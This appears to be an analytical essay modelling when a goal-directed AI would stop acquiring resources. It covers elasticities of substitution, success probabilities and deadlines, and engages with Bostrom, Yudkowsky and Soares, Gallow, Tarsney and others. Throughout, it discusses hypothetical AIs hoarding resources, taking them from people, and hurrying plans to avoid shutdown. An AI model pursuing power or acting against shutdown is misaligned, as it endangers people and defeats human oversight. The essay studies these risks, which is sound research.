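With σ = 1, an AI that acquires all three inputs produces 32 times the output of one that acquires only compute. With σ = 0.5, it produces only 3.5 times as much, because the fixed amount of time caps output at 5. In that case, most of the gain comes early, and going from 10 to 1,024 times the inputs raises output by only another 39 percent.

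The right σ for time depends on the work. Extra copies of an AI can replace elapsed time almost perfectly when they answer separate customers' questions, but not at all when a cell culture needs 30 days to grow. The example also uses the same σ for every pair of inputs, although compute may replace data much more easily than it replaces time.

### Where acquisition stops paying

An agent gains by buying more inputs as long as the extra output is worth more than the extra inputs cost. Suppose time is fixed, σ is 1, the starting bundle of compute, data and energy costs £1, and the agent values each unit of output at £10.

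If prices never change, an agent that can add only compute should stop at about 20 times its original amount, which yields 2.4 times the output. An agent that can add all three inputs should continue to 32,768 times the original bundle, which yields 4,096 times the output. Someone who looked only at the returns to compute would badly underestimate how far the second agent would expand. But with σ = 0.5, even the second agent should stop at about 10 times the original bundle.

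Now suppose the agent is the only buyer and the price of the bundle rises as it buys more. If M is the size of the bundle relative to the start and ε is its supply elasticity, the agent should stop when

10 × 0.8 × M^(−0.2) = (1 + 1/ε) × M^(1/ε)

The left side is the value of the output from one more unit of the bundle, for σ = 1, and the right side is the marginal outlay. The table gives the value of M at which buying stops. Its last column shows an operation with no fixed factor, whose output is M.

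| Supply elasticity (ε) | Time fixed, σ = 0.5 | Time fixed, σ = 1 | Constant returns to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fixed price) | 10 | 32,768 | Never stops |
| 5 | 6.7 | 115 | About 40,000 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 11 | 44 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5 |

An agent with constant returns to scale will keep buying inputs indefinitely only if their price stays below the value of the output they produce. At ε = 1, an agent that could copy its whole operation perfectly would still stop growing at five times its original size.

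These stopping points also depend on how much the agent values output. If each unit were worth £10,000 instead of £10, the figures in the bottom row would be about 44, 1,000 and 5,000. A thousandfold rise in value therefore has much less effect when a fixed factor is hard to replace.

### Output and the chance of success

Many goals either succeed or fail, so extra output helps only as far as it raises the chance of success. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The returns to producing more of something can be very different from the returns to making an outcome more likely.

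Suppose output Y pays for independent attempts at a goal. The chance that at least one succeeds is

p = 1 − e^(−kY)

where k measures how much each unit of output helps. If k is 0.69, each unit halves the remaining chance of failure.

| Output | Chance of success | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 93.8% | 18.8 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 5.9 points |
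| 16 | 99.998% | 0.4 points |

Under constant returns to scale, the agent can double its output by doubling all its inputs, but each doubling raises its chance of success by less than the last. If each unit of output costs £1 and halves the chance of failure, the agent should stop at about 19 units when success is worth £1 million and at about 29 when it is worth £1 billion. Multiplying the value of success by 1,000 justifies only ten more units, because ten halvings cut the chance of failure by a factor of about 1,000.

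If the goal is very hard, though, the chance of success at first rises almost in proportion to output. With k = 0.001, doubling output from 100 to 200 raises the chance from 9.5 to 18.1 percent. Returns diminish strongly only when output reaches the thousands. In practice, the chance of success may also level off below 100 percent, because attempts based on the same mistaken theory will all fail.

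If an agent gives up nothing by acquiring more resources, shrinking gains alone do not make it stop. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and keep checking as long as it had no better use for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can the AI be satisfied*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an uncertain AI would use spare resources to approach certainty "in tiny increments of confidence".

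Both arguments are sensitive to small downsides. After 30 halvings, the chance of failure is about one in a billion. A plan to acquire more resources would then raise that chance if it had even a one-in-a-million chance of provoking someone to destroy the paperclips.

### Deadlines and open-ended goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would only delay the delivery.

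With a later deadline, some acquisition can be worthwhile. Suppose an operation can either copy itself, with a fixed doubling time, or work on its goal. To produce the most by the deadline, it should keep copying until 1.44 doubling times remain, then switch entirely to the goal. If the operation doubles every year, a 90-day deadline is too short for copying to help. With a ten-year deadline, it should expand for about 8.6 years, producing 54 times as much by the end as it would have without expanding.

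An agent that wants to produce as much as possible and has no deadline could always do better by expanding a little longer before it starts producing. It will start only if something else makes it, such as impatience, slowing growth or a risk of losing everything. It also has the strongest reason of any agent here to acquire resources, because it can spread them over many separate products and never needs to finish.

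An AI needs far fewer resources to achieve a single goal with no deadline. If it makes one attempt a year, with an even chance each time, it has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding within ten years without acquiring more resources. But in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes 100 years, because less can go wrong. If an AI had a 1 percent chance each year of being shut down, it would have a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-year plan. The threat of shutdown acts like an uncertain deadline and gives the AI a reason to acquire resources sooner.

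When an agent works on a single research problem, returns can diminish both in turning effort into effective output and in turning that output into a higher chance of success. If the parallelization penalty (λ) is 0.5, the agent needs four times the research effort to double its effective output. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 99.6 percent then takes 64 times the effort, compared with 8 times if output were proportional to effort. Steps that must happen in order can limit the agent further, and more research on the problem is worthless once the agent has solved it.

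### A formal model of taking resources

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the most basic result about acquiring resources. If an agent gains new options without giving up anything, including its old options, the best outcome it can achieve cannot get worse. That outcome may not improve either, and in practice acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked out when an agent would take resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and tries to maximise the total. Resources help it only by making more actions available.

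Their main concept is a *cheap lunch*, a plan that gives back all the resources it uses in a region and yields some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually repay the energy spent on making them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- If a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal plan, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
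- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.
- Even an agent that cares about the region will take some, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

None of these results requires constant returns. A gain of any size is enough, because an agent that takes a cheap lunch doesn't end up with fewer resources. But the theorems show only that the agent will take something, not how much.

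The *Bit Universe* example reaches a stronger conclusion. Each region contains bits that are 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn an ordered bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and cares more about some regions than others. If a region doesn't matter to the agent, it will burn all the ordered bits there, or all but one, provided the other regions contain enough 0s to change.

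Energy has constant returns here in the sense that each unit changes one bit, but the result doesn't depend on that. An agent that changed the most valuable bits first would gain less from each additional unit of energy, but would still burn the whole region because it loses nothing by burning it. The amount of useful work available matters more. With 100 bits to burn and only 60 zeros elsewhere, the agent needs 60 units of energy and has no reason to burn the rest.

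The model also puts no penalty on time, since the agent cares only about the final state and can take as many steps as it likes. It therefore doesn't cover goals with urgent deadlines, such as Gallow's milk delivery.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an indifferent AI would leave people alone if taking their resources used up more than it gained, but they consider that situation implausible. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and, on average, holds around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. These figures cover only what the AI could gain. It would also use up resources in taking them, including to overcome resistance, but would need many fewer if it were far more powerful than humanity.

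Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers might avoid the most harmful trade-offs by making an AI averse to risk or by limiting how much it can value any outcome. The chance of success in the earlier table is limited in this way, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. A limit reduces how much the agent would give up for more resources, but Bostrom's paperclip example shows that the agent may still take resources when it gives up nothing to get them.

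### Gallow's criticism and a reply

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow does not try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. This is the stopping rule for acquisition applied to the first addition, where an agent should acquire nothing if it would give up more than it gains.

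Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the cost low assumes something about the agent's desires. But we can measure part of the cost without knowing those desires. If a plan uses 100 chips and returns 200, it leaves more chips for any goal that needs them. Gallow's point still applies to the time the plan takes, and to an agent that objects to the acquisition itself.

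Gallow also asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were chosen at random. For any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. It does tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open later, but Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

A reader of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gave the example of an agent facing a million decisions in a row. The reader argued that, whatever its desires, the agent would probably begin by gaining technology or resources, because these would give it more control later. Gallow replied that more plans begin with such a step, which makes the step more likely, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. Gallow did not know which effect would be larger in the reader's example. The reader then objected that comparing two complete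 plans is the wrong test, because most of the best plans could begin with such a step even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of probabilities it can bring about for different outcomes. If a new position widens that set in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and compute might widen the set in this way, though Tarsney says it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume they help with every goal.

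Tarsney's result requires only a positive gain, but the risk an agent would accept depends heavily on returns. Suppose an agent can try to double its output, but failure would leave it with nothing. If doubling its output always doubles the value it gets, it should accept any risk below 50 percent, however large its output already is. If it cares only about the chance of success in the earlier table, it should accept a risk of up to 33 percent when its output is 1, but only 5.9 percent when its output is 4 and 0.4 percent when its output is 8.

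This fits Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents unless they would lose a lot by seeking it or their prospects were already very good. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The kind of power an agent wants depends on whether it likes most outcomes and wants to avoid a few bad ones, or dislikes most and wants to bring about a few good ones.

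Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that knowing an agent tends to pursue power is not enough to predict how much it would pursue. Most people want more money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. To predict that an AI would acquire enough power to disempower humanity, one would need to show that its gains would continue to outweigh all the drawbacks up to that point.

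### Acquisition without limit

Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition depends on expansion becoming easier. Once an AI could build a self-reproducing probe, it could settle much of the universe with roughly the effort needed to launch one successful probe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build defences, or computers to plan how to use the planet better.

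This argument does not need constant returns. If each doubling of resources halves the gain from the next unit, expansion remains worthwhile as long as each doubling also cuts that unit's cost by at least half. In markets on Earth, a large buyer's expansion tends to raise prices instead. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI without cheap ways to acquire or use more resources. If an AI starts late, its rivals may also have already taken the resources within reach.

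Bostrom argues that valuing the future less would not stop the expansion. An AI would discount the resources needed to build a probe far in the future as heavily as the resources the probe would bring. This argument holds if the AI can use the resources where the probe finds them. If it needs them at home, more distant resources take longer to arrive. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, resources that take 1,000 years to arrive are worth about 1/22,000 as much as resources available immediately.

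Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to expect no limit to what an AI would acquire. An AI with many goals might satisfy most of them using a single power station, but it would want the rest of the universe if even one goal could always use more resources. Their argument shows that such an AI would value extra resources, but not how much. If the remaining goal made another unit of energy worth only a penny, the AI would stop acquiring energy once a unit cost more than that.

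They also doubt that developers could easily build an AI that makes only a moderate effort. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that planning is simpler and more stable when it keeps pushing the world in one direction than when it pushes a little and then stops. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* adds that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one small solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. Competition might therefore favour AIs that want more resources, even if many would be content with little.

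By contrast, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences would take very little to satisfy. It recommends that developers consider satisfying them when doing so would not make the AI much less useful or risk making it more ambitious. An AI with only such preferences would gain little from acquiring more resources, even if it could expand every input at constant returns.
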